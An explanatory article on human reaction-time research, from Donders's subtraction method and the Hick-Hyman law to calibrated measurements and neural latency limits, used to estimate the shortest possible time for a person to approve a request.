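# How fast can a person respond? Reaction-time limits and the shortest possible human approval

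## What is a reaction time, and what would count as a floor?

Reaction time is the interval between the onset of a signal and the start of a person's response to it. Psychologists have measured it since the mid-nineteenth century to work out how long people take to perceive, decide and act, a field called mental chronometry. Many procedures allow an action only after a person approves it. However good the procedure is, the person needs some time to see the request, judge it and answer, and laboratory measurements can put a lower limit on that time.

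A typical experiment consists of many short trials. *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) describes each trial as opening with a warning, such as a light or a tone. After a brief wait, the test signal appears, and the person answers as quickly and accurately as possible, usually by pressing a key. Experimenters often pay people for speed and accuracy, or tell them their times, to keep them trying.

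Reaction time ends when the response begins. Movement time is how long the response itself takes, and the two add up to the time for the whole task. When a finger already rests on a key, movement time is so small that most experimenters ignore it, but outside the laboratory it is often larger. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) reviewed the use of reaction-time research in computer interface design in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* They point out that in realistic tasks, movement time is more often than not the larger part of the total. Someone who has to move a pointer across a screen to a button has started to respond long before the computer receives an answer.

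Until about 1850, many scholars believed that thought was instantaneous and so could not be timed. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz changed that when he used reaction times to estimate how fast signals travel along human nerves. His estimate was about 50 metres per second, slower than sound. At that speed, a signal crosses a metre of nerve in 20 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). People take roughly 200 ms to press a key when a light comes on, so nerve travel accounts for only a small part of the delay.

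### Donders's three tasks

In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders and his student de Jaager began trying to find out what takes up the rest. Donders's idea, in a translation quoted in *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015), was to "interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action". He would time a simple task, add one mental operation, time it again, and take the difference as the duration of the added operation.

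Donders needed three tasks for this. In the simple task, which he called A, there is one signal and one response, and the person knows both beforehand but not when the signal will come. Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* illustrates it with a panel that holds one light bulb and one button. In the choice task (B), there are two bulbs, each with its own button, and the person must press the button for the bulb that lights up. In the go/no-go task (C), there are several signals but only one response, which the person gives to one signal and withholds from the others.

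Donders reasoned that all three tasks require a person to notice a signal and move. The go/no-go task also requires the person to tell the signals apart. The choice task requires all of this, and the person must also pick the response that fits. The times in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Task | What the person does | Mental work, according to Donders | Invented time |
|---|---|---|---|
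| Simple (A) | Presses the key when the light comes on | Notice, move | 200 ms |
| Go/no-go (C) | Presses the key for red, does nothing for green | Notice, tell apart, move | 250 ms |
| Choice (B) | Presses the left key for red, the right key for green | Notice, tell apart, pick a response, move | 290 ms |

Subtracting the simple time from the go/no-go time gives 50 ms for telling the signals apart. Subtracting the go/no-go time from the choice time gives 40 ms for picking the response.

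The method caught on quickly. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first official experimental psychology laboratory, added a fourth task, in which people gave the same response to every signal, but only once they thought they had identified it. He claimed to have used the four tasks to isolate and time more than half a dozen mental processes.

The subtraction is valid only if mental operations run strictly one after another, so that their durations add up, and if a new operation can be added without changing the others, which psychologists call pure insertion. The second condition is the weak one. In 1893 Wundt's student Oswald Külpe attacked the method because laboratories got substantially different durations for the same operation, depending on their subjects' experience and frame of mind. Meyer and colleagues think the likely cause was a failure of pure insertion, since changing the task may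 alter existing operations as well as add a new one.

In the simple task a person knows which finger will move and can have it ready, while in the choice task either finger may have to move. If the readier finger moves sooner, part of the 90 ms difference between the simple and choice times in the table does not come from telling lights apart or picking keys. Danek and Mordkoff (2011), in *Unequal motor durations under simple-, go/no-go, and choice-RT tasks*, tested this by recording the lateralized readiness potential, an electrical brain signal that appears when one hand in particular prepares to move, and measuring the lag between its onset and the response. The lag was shorter in the simple task than in the go/no-go or choice task, so the duration of the final motor part of the response did change with the task. An earlier study by Miller and Low, using much the same approach, had found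 no such difference. Because the two studies disagree, it seems unwise to treat any duration obtained by Donders's subtraction as exact.

### The stages of a response

The general picture behind the method has lasted better than the method. On this picture a person who responds to a signal goes through four stages:

- **Detect:** register that something has happened.
- **Identify:** work out which signal it is.
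- **Select:** settle which response goes with that signal. Psychologists call this response selection.
- **Move:** prepare and start the movement.

A simple reaction requires only detecting a signal and moving. When the correct response depends on which signal appears, the person must also identify the signal and select a response. These choice reactions slow further as the number of possible signals grows, a pattern known as Hick's law.

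Researchers still divide up reaction times by subtraction. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand. They estimated each person's button-press time from a separate test of rapid finger tapping and subtracted it from that person's reaction time. The remainder, which they interpreted as the time needed to detect the signal, averaged 131 ms of the 231 ms total. This split depends on an assumption much like Donders's, that pressing a button takes as long during rapid tapping as in response to a light.

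In 1969 the American psychologist Saul Sternberg found a way to study stages without adding or removing any. He kept the task the same and made parts of it harder. Suppose that a blurred signal slows people by 40 ms and an awkward pairing of signals with keys slows them by 60 ms (these figures are also invented). If both together slow people by 100 ms, the delays simply add, so the two difficulties probably act on different stages. If both together slow people by 130 ms, they probably share a stage. In Sternberg's experiments on short-term memory, the effects of the display's visual quality, the length of the memorised list and the probability of each response added in this way. He concluded that there were at least three stages, for encoding the signal, searching memory and selecting the response.

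Sternberg's inference also fails if stages overlap. In 1979 James McClelland worked out a model in which each process continuously passes partial results to the next before it finishes. He showed that delays in such a model could add even though the stages weren't strictly separate, and could fail to add even when they arose in different processes.

A measured reaction time is the total time from signal to response, and that measurement is valid whether the stages run in strict order or overlap. The stage model matters for a floor only when someone argues that a particular part of the response could be shortened, skipped or run alongside something else.

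### The wait before the signal

The foreperiod is the wait between the warning, or the previous signal, and the signal to respond. Experimenters vary its length because someone who knew exactly when the signal would come could time their response in advance and ignore it.

Varying the wait before a signal doesn't remove expectation altogether. In *The effects of brief variable foreperiods on simple reaction time* (1989), highly practised people waited 300, 400, 500, 600 or 700 ms, at random, for a visual signal. The longer they had waited, the faster they responded. People seem to ready themselves as the signal becomes more likely. If the five waits are equally likely, the chance that the signal comes at 300 ms is one in five. If it hasn't come by then, the chance rises to one in four at 400 ms, one in three at 500 ms and one in two at 600 ms, and at 700 ms the signal is certain. When the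 experimenters left the signal out of a tenth of the trials, so that it was no longer certain even at 700 ms, reaction times no longer fell in a straight line.

If every wait in a block of trials is the same length, the effect reverses and people respond more slowly after longer waits. The usual explanation is that they judge long intervals less precisely and so can't prepare for the right moment. In both cases, reaction time depends on how well the person could predict the signal as well as on the signal itself. A laboratory warning about a second before the signal is much more help than most people get when a request appears on their screen.

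### Three meanings of "floor"

People who talk about the limit of human reaction time may mean quite different numbers.

One possible floor is the average response time of prepared people, which most studies report. It is the right figure for what to expect of a typical person on a good day, but it isn't a limit in any strict sense, since about half of all responses are faster. The average also includes any delay the equipment adds. Woods and colleagues measured a delay of about 18 ms in their equipment and subtracted it, which lowered their mean from 231 ms to 213 ms. They also cite work in which computer hardware inflated reaction times by as much as 100 ms. A floor taken from a badly calibrated study would therefore be too high.

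Another possible floor is the time of the fastest people, or of a person's fastest trials. Anyone who claims that no human could answer within a given time needs this figure. It is harder to determine than an average because any large set of trials includes a few very fast responses, and some of them are luck. A person expecting the light sometimes presses just before it appears, or so soon after that the light could not have influenced the press.

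In its strictest sense, a floor is the time below which the signal cannot have caused the response. The signal has to pass through the eye, nerves and brain to the muscles, and a press that comes sooner than this allows is a guess. Researchers need such a limit to clean their data, but they don't agree on where it lies. Woods and colleagues counted any response within 110 ms of the signal as a false alarm. *A double-blind, placebo-controlled study evaluating the effects of caffeine and L-theanine* ignored responses under 150 ms in its simple reaction task. Both cut-offs are conventions, and neither catches every guess. In the New Zealand study, people who made more false alarms also had shorter average reaction times, probably because, as Woods and colleagues suggest, some of their guesses came just after 110 ms and were counted as real responses.

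The gap between real responses and guesses is narrow. A typical person's times in that study had a mean of 231 ms and a trial-to-trial standard deviation of 40 ms. A response two standard deviations faster than average would have taken about 150 ms, the shortest time the caffeine study counted as a response. Nobody can tell from a single fast press whether the person reacted or guessed. Separating the two takes many trials, including some where the right answer is to do nothing.

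### The approval step

Here, an approval step is the time from when a request reaches a person to when the system registers an answer that depends on what the request says. An operator who presses "approve" whenever a window pops up is doing Donders's simple task, and may well be as fast as people are in that task, but the request's content has not affected the press. When the answer depends on the content, the person has to identify the request before answering. This is a choice reaction if there is one button for "approve" and another for "refuse", and a go/no-go reaction if the only button is "approve" and unanswered requests lapse. A floor for approvals therefore can't come from simple reaction times, although they are the shortest and the most often quoted.

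The step also continues after the reaction time ends. It includes the movement and the delay before the computer registers the press, which can be 20 ms or more for an ordinary mouse. Experimenters treat that delay as an error to subtract, but it is part of the time an approver has to wait.

Laboratory times are lower bounds for this step mainly because the participants were practised and the conditions were easy. The New Zealand volunteers did 20 practice trials in a quiet room. They then took a test of about four minutes, watching for a large, high-contrast target with a finger on a gaming mouse whose button moved two millimetres. Participants in choice experiments could practise much more. William Hick, the British psychologist after whom Hick's law is named, did more than 8,000 practice trials before his first experiment, using ten lamps and ten Morse keys, one under each finger. A lamp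 lit up every five seconds, and his only task was to press the matching key.

An approver at work rarely has any of these advantages. Requests arrive without warning, in the middle of other tasks, and vary too much for anyone to rehearse them 8,000 times. The approver also has to find each request on the screen, read it and weigh it, rather than just see a lamp light up. Liu and colleagues argue that interface designers would learn more by studying visual search and decision making than by applying a law derived from lamps and keys. Each of these differences should lengthen the approval, so the laboratory figure still works as a lower bound, though the true minimum for a real request may be far higher.

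## How fast can a person respond to a single expected signal?

A prepared young adult takes about 200 ms on average to press a button when a light appears. The best evidence for that figure is the New Zealand study by Woods and colleagues, because they measured how much time their own equipment added.

Their volunteers pressed a mouse button with the index finger of their preferred hand whenever a black-and-white bull's eye appeared for 200 ms to the left or right of a central cross. The interval between bull's eyes varied randomly from 1.0 to 1.8 seconds, and each person did 120 scored trials. The raw average was 231 ms, and subtracting 17.8 ms of equipment delay gives the corrected 213 ms. The monitor took 11.0 ms to show an image after receiving it, and the computer took 6.8 ms to register that the mouse button had closed. The researchers measured the monitor's delay with a light sensor,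 and the mouse's by taking it apart and closing the switch with a relay.

Reaction time did not differ significantly by sex or education, but it rose with age by 0.55 ms per year. It went from 218 ms at ages 18 to 24 to 239 ms at ages 59 to 65, or from 200 to about 222 ms after correction. This increase of about 22 ms over forty years is smaller than the 28 ms difference between responses after the shortest and longest waits, and much smaller than the 40 ms standard deviation of one person's responses from trial to trial. People also slowed by about 9 ms between the first 20 trials and the last 20.

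Almost all of the slowing with age seems to come from the movement. The estimated time to detect the signal was 126 ms in the youngest group and 128 ms in the oldest, while the time to press the button increased with age.

Woods and colleagues repeated the test on 189 Californians with identical equipment and got 238 ms, or 220 ms corrected. They attribute the small difference mainly to a wider range of waits between signals. The paper declares that David Woods is affiliated with the company that develops the timing software used in both experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion that precise timing matters. Another laboratory could easily check the measured delays. Because of its 110 ms cut-off, the study also can't show whether anyone really responded sooner.

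### Why other studies got slower times

Woods and colleagues compared their results with other large computer-based studies of the same kind of task. Average reaction times ranged from 233 ms, among 4,896 adults aged 20 to 59, to 397 ms, among 196 people aged 20 to 89. This 164 ms gap is far too large to come from differences between the participants alone. One study averaged 358 ms for 900 people who were all about 55. They were nine years older than the average New Zealand volunteer, but at 0.55 ms per year of age, that should add only about 5 ms.

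Equipment is one likely cause. In another of the studies, the same 150 people averaged 256 ms on a purpose-built box and 274 ms on a PC. Ordinary computers can add much more delay. *Visuomotor adaptation to constant and varying delays in a target acquisition task* reports that the cursor in its own laboratory set-up, filmed at 400 frames per second, moved 89.5 ms after the mouse did, a delay it describes as typical. *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing* raises the same concern about online concussion tests, most of which run on whatever computer the user has.

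The tests also differed in ways that would slow people down whatever the equipment. Several studies gave 8 practice trials and 20 scored trials, compared with 20 and 120 in New Zealand. Fainter signals take longer to detect, and stiff buttons with longer travel take longer to press. The rule for discarding very slow responses also shifts the average. Woods and colleagues don't claim to know how much each difference contributed, because many of the earlier papers didn't report these details.

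### Were the Victorians faster?

Between 1884 and 1893, the English scientist Francis Galton recorded visual reaction times of 181 to 189 ms in people aged 18 to 60. None of the large computer-based studies, including the New Zealand one, has found a group average that short. If Galton's figures are right, the shortest group averages were lower in his day than they are now.

Michael Woodley, Jan te Nijenhuis and Raegan Murphy treated the difference as a real change in people's reaction times in *Were the Victorians cleverer than us?* (2013). They combined Galton's results with later ones and estimated that reactions had slowed by 77 ms between 1889 and 2004. They interpreted the slowing as evidence that general intelligence had declined, because people with quick reactions tend to do somewhat better on intelligence tests.

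Dodonova and Dodonov disagreed in *Is there any evidence of historical slowing of reaction time?*. They reconstructed a pendulum like the one Galton had used for timing, questioned whether such an instrument was suitable, and argued that the later studies' methods differed too much to compare their results. They also argued from Galton's notebooks that he had kept only the fastest of each person's three attempts.

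If a person's times follow a bell curve, the fastest of three attempts is on average about 0.85 standard deviations quicker than their mean. With a trial-to-trial standard deviation of 50 ms, the difference is about 42 ms. Woods and colleagues put the correction for this at 35 to 43 ms, which would mean that Galton's subjects averaged about 216 to 232 ms. Woods and colleagues' own figure of 213 ms is slightly faster.

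Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015), in *The Victorians were still faster than us*, accepted that Galton had kept the fastest attempts but used a smaller correction, which gave his younger subjects an average of 208.5 ms. They compared this with three large British samples of roughly the same age from the 1980s, which averaged 225, 231 and 238 ms after deductions for equipment, key-pressing and, in one case, long waits before the signal. They estimated that reactions had slowed by 22.8 ms per century, about a third of the rate they had first claimed.

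The reanalysis reports a very narrow confidence interval for this trend, but the interval seems to be based on a count of 6,622 people, while the trend line is fitted to only four averages. Three of those averages date from the 1980s and differ from one another by up to 13 ms. The deductions from the measured times are also bigger than the effect. For the slowest of these three samples, the researchers subtracted 63 ms, of which 53 ms was an estimate of the screen's lag that other people made decades later. If that estimate is 15 ms too low, the sample's corrected average falls below the other two. The reanalysis covers only Britain, so it leaves out the young New Zealanders, who averaged 200 to 203 ms with no deduction for key-pressing.

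Parker suggested in 2014 that differences in signal brightness, and mixing sounds with lights, might explain the trend toward slower reactions. Woodley's side replied in *Do variable signal luminances and confounded stimuli contribute to slowing simple RT* (2015) that neither was likely to matter. Madison, Woodley of Menie and Sänger (2016), in *Secular Slowing of Auditory Simple Reaction Time in Sweden (1959–1985)*, ran their own tests on 7,081 Swedes, using sounds as signals, to avoid comparing results between laboratories. They estimated that reactions had slowed by 3 to 16 ms across 27 birth years. But the people born later were also younger when tested, so the estimate depends heavily on how much slowing one attributes to age.

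The evidence for a real slowdown looks weak. The dispute hardly matters for setting a lower limit, because after each side's corrections, all the averages for young adults fall between about 200 and 240 ms.

### Sight, hearing and touch

A phone can buzz or beep instead of lighting up, and people respond to some of these signals sooner than to a light.

The most carefully calibrated recent comparison is *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators' Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation* (Labunskas, Dambrauskas and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether touch could speed up surgeons who operate by remote control. Volunteers held a guidewire, the thin wire that surgeons thread through blood vessels, and moved it as soon as they noticed a signal. The signal was a set of green lights, a loud beep, a tug on the wire, or a vibration under the other hand. The researchers measured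 the delay of each kind of signal with an oscilloscope and compensated for it, leaving an error of less than 5 ms.

Two other studies allow a partial check. *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* includes reaction times to light and sound for a healthy comparison group. *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load* compares reaction times to a light and to a weak electric current on the skin. All times in the table are in milliseconds, and all are means except the medians in the last row.

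| Group | Light | Sound | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labunskas and colleagues, ages 18–25 | 221 | 192 | 215 |
| Labunskas and colleagues, ages 35–45 | 274 | 244 | 258 |
| Labunskas and colleagues, ages 55–65 | 298 | 251 | 279 |
| *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries*, healthy group | 250 | 211 | – |
| *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity* | 360 | – | 329 |

The rows come from different studies and are not comparable with one another, but the differences within each row are fairly consistent. People respond to sound 29 to 47 ms faster than to light, and to touch 6 to 31 ms faster than to light. The type of touch matters, though. The youngest volunteers took 308 ms to respond to the vibration, which Labunskas and colleagues had deliberately made about as weak as a mobile phone's.

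Brain recordings suggest that the difference comes from how quickly the brain first responds to each kind of signal. In *Onset timing of letter processing in auditory and visual sensory cortices*, the part of the brain that handles sound became active 34 ms before the part that handles vision, about the same as the advantage in the table. In *Keeping in touch with the visual system*, the brain responded to a vibration on the hand after about 30 ms and to small lights at the edge of vision after about 80 ms.

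The fast times for sound come from tests with a beep that means only one thing, and hearing's advantage can vanish when people have to make out what they hear. In the same letter experiment, the median response time to target letters was 576 ms when people heard them and 518 ms when they saw them. A spoken letter takes time to unfold, whereas a written one appears all at once.

Labunskas and colleagues also gave people the lights and the tug together. Responses averaged 227 ms across all ages, 40 ms faster than to the lights alone and 26 ms faster than to the tug alone. The researchers credit the way the brain combines the senses. Much of the gain could have a simpler explanation, because a person with two signals can respond to whichever registers first. If response times to the two signals were independent, with the same average and a standard deviation of 40 ms each, the shorter of the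 two would average about 23 ms less than either alone.

The study's results for older groups warrant more caution. The time to respond to light rose by 77 ms between the youngest and oldest groups, which were roughly 38 years apart. That is about 2 ms per year, nearly four times the New Zealand rate. The type of movement may be part of the reason. Woods and colleagues suggest that heavier or longer movements exaggerate the effects of age, and moving a guidewire takes more work than clicking a gaming mouse. The sample was also small, with about 30 people in each age group and ten scored responses to each signal. The researchers excluded 16 of the 105 people who enrolled because their times were too far from the average, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the device they tested.

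### The fastest people

Some young adults can be much faster than the 200 ms average. In the youngest New Zealand group, people's personal averages had a standard deviation of 19.5 ms. If those averages follow a bell curve, about one young adult in forty would average 161 ms or less, which is two standard deviations below the group's corrected average. This is a rough extrapolation from 86 people, and the true cutoff is probably somewhat higher because reaction times usually have a long slow tail and a short fast one.

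Elite athletes respond faster than comparison groups, though the gap varies. *Faster visual reaction times in elite athletes* reports averages of 249 ms for female cricketers and 312 ms for other women, and 277 ms for male cricketers and 296 ms for other men. Male rugby players averaged 279 ms, which was not a statistically significant difference from other men. All of these averages are much slower than those of the ordinary New Zealand volunteers, almost certainly because of the equipment and the test, in which targets could appear at the centre or to either side, rather than because the athletes were slow.

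Research on video game players has produced similar results. *Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players* (Szabo, Stoian and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 adults who played League of Legends, a fast online strategy game, for at least 20 hours a week with 36 who played little or nothing. The players responded to a change of colour 45 ms faster with the right hand and 48 ms faster with the left. Each person did only five trials per hand, in a web browser, and the records do not show what computers, screens or mice they used. The design can't show whether playing makes people faster or whether fast people enjoy playing.

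Professional esports players presumably come closest to the minimum. *Biomarkers of professional cybersportsmen* found that they reacted faster with a mouse click than with a key press, and faster than novices in both simple and choice tasks. It also cites an earlier study that found no such difference among League of Legends players, and suggests that shooting games depend more on fast reactions. None of these studies combines a trained group with calibrated equipment, so none gives a reason to put a trained group's average much below 200 ms. They do show that groups commonly differ by 20 to 60 ms, which is roughly what one would expect from the spread among ordinary young adults.

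### How much time the body needs

Adding up the shortest measured time for each step from eye to finger gives an estimate of the strictest kind of lower limit on reaction time. A press that comes sooner is almost certainly a guess, like the start of a sprinter who anticipates the gun.

**From the eye to the visual cortex.** Cells at the back of the eye turn light into nerve signals, which pass through a relay deep in the brain to the visual cortex at the back of the head. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical response. According to *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, the first detectable event, the N40, occurs at about 40 ms and probably comes from the relay. The next, the P100, follows about 70 ms later, or more if the signal has less contrast. The first input to the cortex arrives between the two. It is reflected in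 an early component, the C1, which peaks before 100 ms according to *Temporal kinetics of brain state effects on visual perception*. In *Keeping in touch with the visual system*, the response to small lights emerged at 80 ms. That is a reasonable working figure for the signal's arrival in the cortex, though a large, bright signal in the centre of vision may get there somewhat sooner.

**From the motor cortex to the hand.** The motor cortex is the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. Researchers measure the delay from there to the hand by applying a magnetic pulse to the head above the motor cortex and recording when a hand muscle responds. *Covariation of the amplitude and latency of motor evoked potentials* (Vallence, Rurak and colleagues, 2023) describes this delay as the sum of the times for processing in the cortex, travel down to the spinal cord, processing there, and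 crossing from nerve to muscle. In *Normal parameters for diagnostic transcranial magnetic stimulation using a parabolic coil*, Jitsakulchaidej, Wivatvongvana and Kitisak (2022) set out to establish normal values for the delay in a thumb muscle, accounting for height and arm length because longer arms have longer nerves.

*Tremor and Dysmetria in Multiple Sclerosis* treats a nerve signal's travel time from the cortex to the neck as abnormal if it exceeds 9.48 ms, a limit based on 86 healthy people. The signal then travels about 80 cm from the neck to the hand, which takes 16 ms at Helmholtz's estimate of 50 metres per second, for a total of about 25 ms.

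**From muscle activation to force.** A muscle's electrical activity starts before the muscle pulls on anything, because it first has to stretch its own elastic tissue. *Detection of the electromechanical delay and its components during voluntary isometric contraction* cites delays from 8.5 ms, when experimenters stimulated a leg nerve with a strong electric current, to 125 ms, when people contracted the muscle themselves. The range is wide because a voluntary contraction builds up gradually. According to *Speeding-up while growing-up*, the time from muscle activation to a finished response depends on how quickly and synchronously the brain's command recruits the muscle's fibres. The 8.5 ms delay is therefore close to the purely mechanical minimum, and someone pressing a button voluntarily is unlikely to achieve it.

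| Part of the route | Shortest time |
|---|---|
| Eye to visual cortex | about 80 ms |
| Motor cortex to hand muscle | about 25 ms |
| Muscle activation to force | 8.5 ms |
| Total | about 114 ms |

The total combines measurements from different people and muscles, and part of it is calculated, so its last digit is not meaningful. It also includes no time for anything that happens between the visual cortex and the motor cortex. Still, it is very close to 110 ms, the cutoff below which Woods and colleagues discarded responses.

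A more direct check comes from *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching*, in which people reached towards a target while a cursor showed their hand's position. Sometimes the experimenters shifted the cursor to one side. Activity in a shoulder muscle changed about 100 ms after the shift appeared, which is close to the 105 ms total for the first two parts of the table. This is probably about as fast as vision can influence a muscle in a deliberate movement, because the shoulder is nearer to the brain than the hand is and the arm was already moving.

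On these figures, an average reaction of 213 ms is about 100 ms longer than the shortest possible route would take. Some of the extra time is the gradual build-up of force in the finger. The rest is the time the brain takes to register the signal and release the movement. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* recorded brain activity and key presses in the same people and found a similar gap. The visual response to an arrow peaked at 106 to 114 ms, and the key press came about 150 ms later, at about 265 ms.

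Experimenters can shorten that remainder with a sound loud enough to make people jump. If a person has already prepared a movement, the sound sets it off early, whether or not they mean to move. *Responses to startling acoustic stimuli indicate that movement-related activation is constant* puts the time from such a sound to the first muscle activity at under 70 ms. The paper argues that this is too short for the normal route through the cortex and suggests that the sound triggers the prepared movement involuntarily. In *Early and Unintentional Release of Planned Motor Actions during Motor Cortical Preparation*, the median time to the movement itself was 91 to 114 ms when people could predict when they would have to move and the sound came within half a second of that moment. When they had to wait for a signal to move, it was 137 to 161 ms.

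## Why do responses slow as the number of alternatives grows?

Choice reactions slow down as alternatives are added. In the early 1950s, William Hick and the American psychologist Ray Hyman found that the slowing follows a simple rule when the alternatives are measured in units of information.

### Bits and entropy

Uncertainty is measured in bits, a unit from the theory of communication that the American mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. One bit is the uncertainty a person loses on learning which of two equally likely things happened. Four equally likely lamps carry 2 bits, because narrowing four possibilities to one takes two halvings, and eight carry 3 bits. In general, *n* equally likely alternatives carry log₂ *n* bits.

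When some alternatives are likelier than others, a person learns more from a rare event than from a common one. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Entropy is the average of these amounts, weighted by how often each event happens. Suppose there are four lamps, and lamp A lights up on 13 trials out of 16 while B, C and D each light up on one.

| Lamp | Probability | Bits when it lights up | Share of the average |
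|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13/16 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B | 1/16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| C | 1/16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| D | 1/16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | | | 0.99 |

If all four lamps were equally likely to light up, the entropy would be 2 bits. Because lamp A lights up so often, the person is on average no more uncertain than someone facing two equally likely lamps.

### Merkel's numerals and Hick's lamps

This line of work started with data from 1885, when the German researcher Julius Merkel published choice reaction times for one to ten alternatives. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, describes his set-up. The signals were the Arabic numerals 1 to 5 for the fingers of the right hand and the Roman numerals I to V for the left. The subject waited with all ten fingers on keys and raised the finger that matched the numeral. Merkel, like Donders, wanted to separate the time taken to recognise a signal from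 the time taken to choose a response.

In 1952 Hick reexamined these figures using Shannon's theory and saw that the times rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of numerals. He then collected his own data on the ten lamps and ten keys, with himself as the subject. According to *Hick's Law in a Stochastic Race Model with Speed–Accuracy Tradeoff* (Usher, Olami and McClelland, 2002), he kept errors out of the results by running several blocks of trials for each number of lamps, trying to go as fast as he could without mistakes, and reporting the block that followed his first error-free one.

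The formula he fitted to his own times was

RT = 0.518 × log₁₀(*n* + 1) seconds,

where *n* is the number of lamps. For two lamps, log₁₀ 3 is 0.477, which gives 247 ms. For ten lamps, log₁₀ 11 is 1.041, which gives 539 ms. One bit corresponds to a factor of two, and 0.518 × log₁₀ 2 is 0.156 seconds, so each bit costs 156 ms. Put the other way round, Hick was handling a little over six bits per second.

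| Lamps | Time from Hick's formula | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 ms | – |
| 2 | 247 ms | 91 ms |
| 4 | 362 ms | 115 ms |
| 8 | 494 ms | 132 ms |

The "+1" accounts for the person not knowing when a lamp will light up. At any moment, one of the *n* lamps might come on or none might, and Hick counted "none" as one more alternative. With a single lamp, the person still has to tell "now" from "not yet", so the formula gives 156 ms instead of zero. The "+1" also makes doubling the number of lamps add somewhat less than 156 ms, because going from two lamps to four, for example, raises *n* + 1 only from three to five.

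The formula contains no constant apart from the extra alternative, so it treats the whole reaction time as time spent on information. But the signal needs around 100 ms to get from the eye to the hand muscles, however many lamps there are. Later researchers have mostly preferred RT = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*, in which *a* covers everything that doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*, which simulates decisions by networks of nerve cells, calls this version more plausible for that reason. Both versions matched the simulated times closely, with R² (the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for) above 0.95 in every case, so the fit hardly helps to choose between them.

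Hick's first experiment does not show whether responses slow because of the added information. He raised the uncertainty only by adding lamps, so any explanation in which more lamps mean more work would fit his results about as well.

### Hyman's three ways of changing the uncertainty

Hyman addressed this problem in a 1953 experiment with four subjects, who each gave about 15,000 responses. They answered each light by saying a short name that Hyman had assigned to it.

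He varied the uncertainty in three ways. In the first experiment he changed the number of equally likely lights from one to eight, as Hick had. In the second he made some lights more common than others, as in the example with lamps A to D. In the third he changed the odds that one light would follow another. With two lights, if the same one comes on again four times out of five, a person who has just seen the left light can be fairly confident that it will come on next. Each light still appears on half of all trials, but the average uncertainty is 0.72 bits instead of 1.

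For each subject, the mean times rose in a straight line with the number of bits, and it made little difference which of the three methods had produced them. The slope and starting point varied from person to person, so Hyman ended up with four lines. One subject's line was

RT = 212 ms + 153 ms × bits.

This person would take 212 ms when the light was known in advance, 365 ms for two equally likely lights and 671 ms for eight. Each bit adds 153 ms, almost the same as Hick's 156 ms. The times are longer than Hick's, as one would expect, since recalling a made-up name is harder than pressing the key under one's finger.

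Hyman's result is much stronger evidence than Hick's that uncertainty affects response time. In his second and third experiments, Hyman changed the uncertainty without changing the number of lights, and response times changed with the uncertainty. The name *Hick's law* is therefore slightly unfair, and many psychologists call it the Hick-Hyman law.

The line only holds for averages over a whole block of trials, though. Hyman also looked at response times to individual lights in the blocks where some lights were rare. If the law applied to each light separately, the subject above should have taken 824 ms to respond to a light that carried 4 bits, which comes on once in 16 trials. The subject actually took 585 ms, much slower than for a common light but 239 ms faster than the law predicts.

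If responses to the rare lights are faster than predicted and the average still falls on the line, responses to the common lights must be slower than predicted. In the example with lamps A to D, the line predicts 258 ms for lamp A and 824 ms for each of the others, which gives an average of 364 ms over the whole block. If responses to the rare lamps take 585 ms, responses to lamp A would have to take about 313 ms to keep the average at 364 ms. Reaction times to common and rare signals therefore differ less than expected from the signals' information content.

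Someone approving requests faces this situation, since requests that should be refused are usually rare. The law does not reliably predict how long a rare refusal takes, but refusals, the responses that matter most, are slower than average.

Pavão, Savietto and colleagues (2016), in *On Sequence Learning Models*, had people respond to a target that moved between locations, with some moves more likely than others, much as in Hyman's third experiment. They found that an S-shaped curve described the relation between uncertainty and reaction time better than a straight line did. A straight line seems to be a good summary over the range that Hick and Hyman tested, but a worse one for people who are learning a sequence.

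### Three explanations of the logarithm

Hick proposed that people gain information at a fixed rate. He pictured the choice as a series of steps, each ruling out half of the remaining lamps. With eight lamps, the person might first decide whether the lit lamp is on the left or right, then which half of that side it is in, then which of the last two it is. If each step takes about 150 ms, reaction time rises by about 150 ms each time the number of lamps doubles.

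The British psychologist Donald Laming argued against this account from 1968 onwards. Shannon's theorem limits how fast a channel can carry messages, and a sender gets close to that limit only by efficiently coding many messages together. A person in Hick's experiment responds to each lamp before seeing the next. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes Laming as saying that the task "affords no opportunity for the sophisticated coding on which Shannon's theorem depends".

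Hyman's rare lights are also hard to reconcile with a fixed rate. If each bit took a fixed time, a signal that carried 4 bits should take 4 times as long to process as a signal that carried 1. People responded to the rare lights 239 ms faster than that predicts. The theory could still hold if people use a poor code, in which common signals get more steps than they need and rare ones fewer, but then the fixed rate no longer explains why the averages fall on the line.

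#### A race between accumulators

Usher and colleagues derive the logarithmic slowdown without assuming a limit on the flow of information. In their model, each possible response has an accumulator, a running total of the evidence for it. When a signal appears, the total for the correct response tends to climb, while the others drift up and down at random because the evidence is noisy. The person responds as soon as any total reaches a threshold.

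With two alternatives, there is one wrong accumulator, and a small chance that noise will carry it to the threshold before the correct one. With eight alternatives, there are seven wrong accumulators, any of which could reach the threshold first by chance, so the person would make far more errors at the same threshold. Raising the threshold makes these errors less likely, but the correct accumulator then takes longer to reach it.

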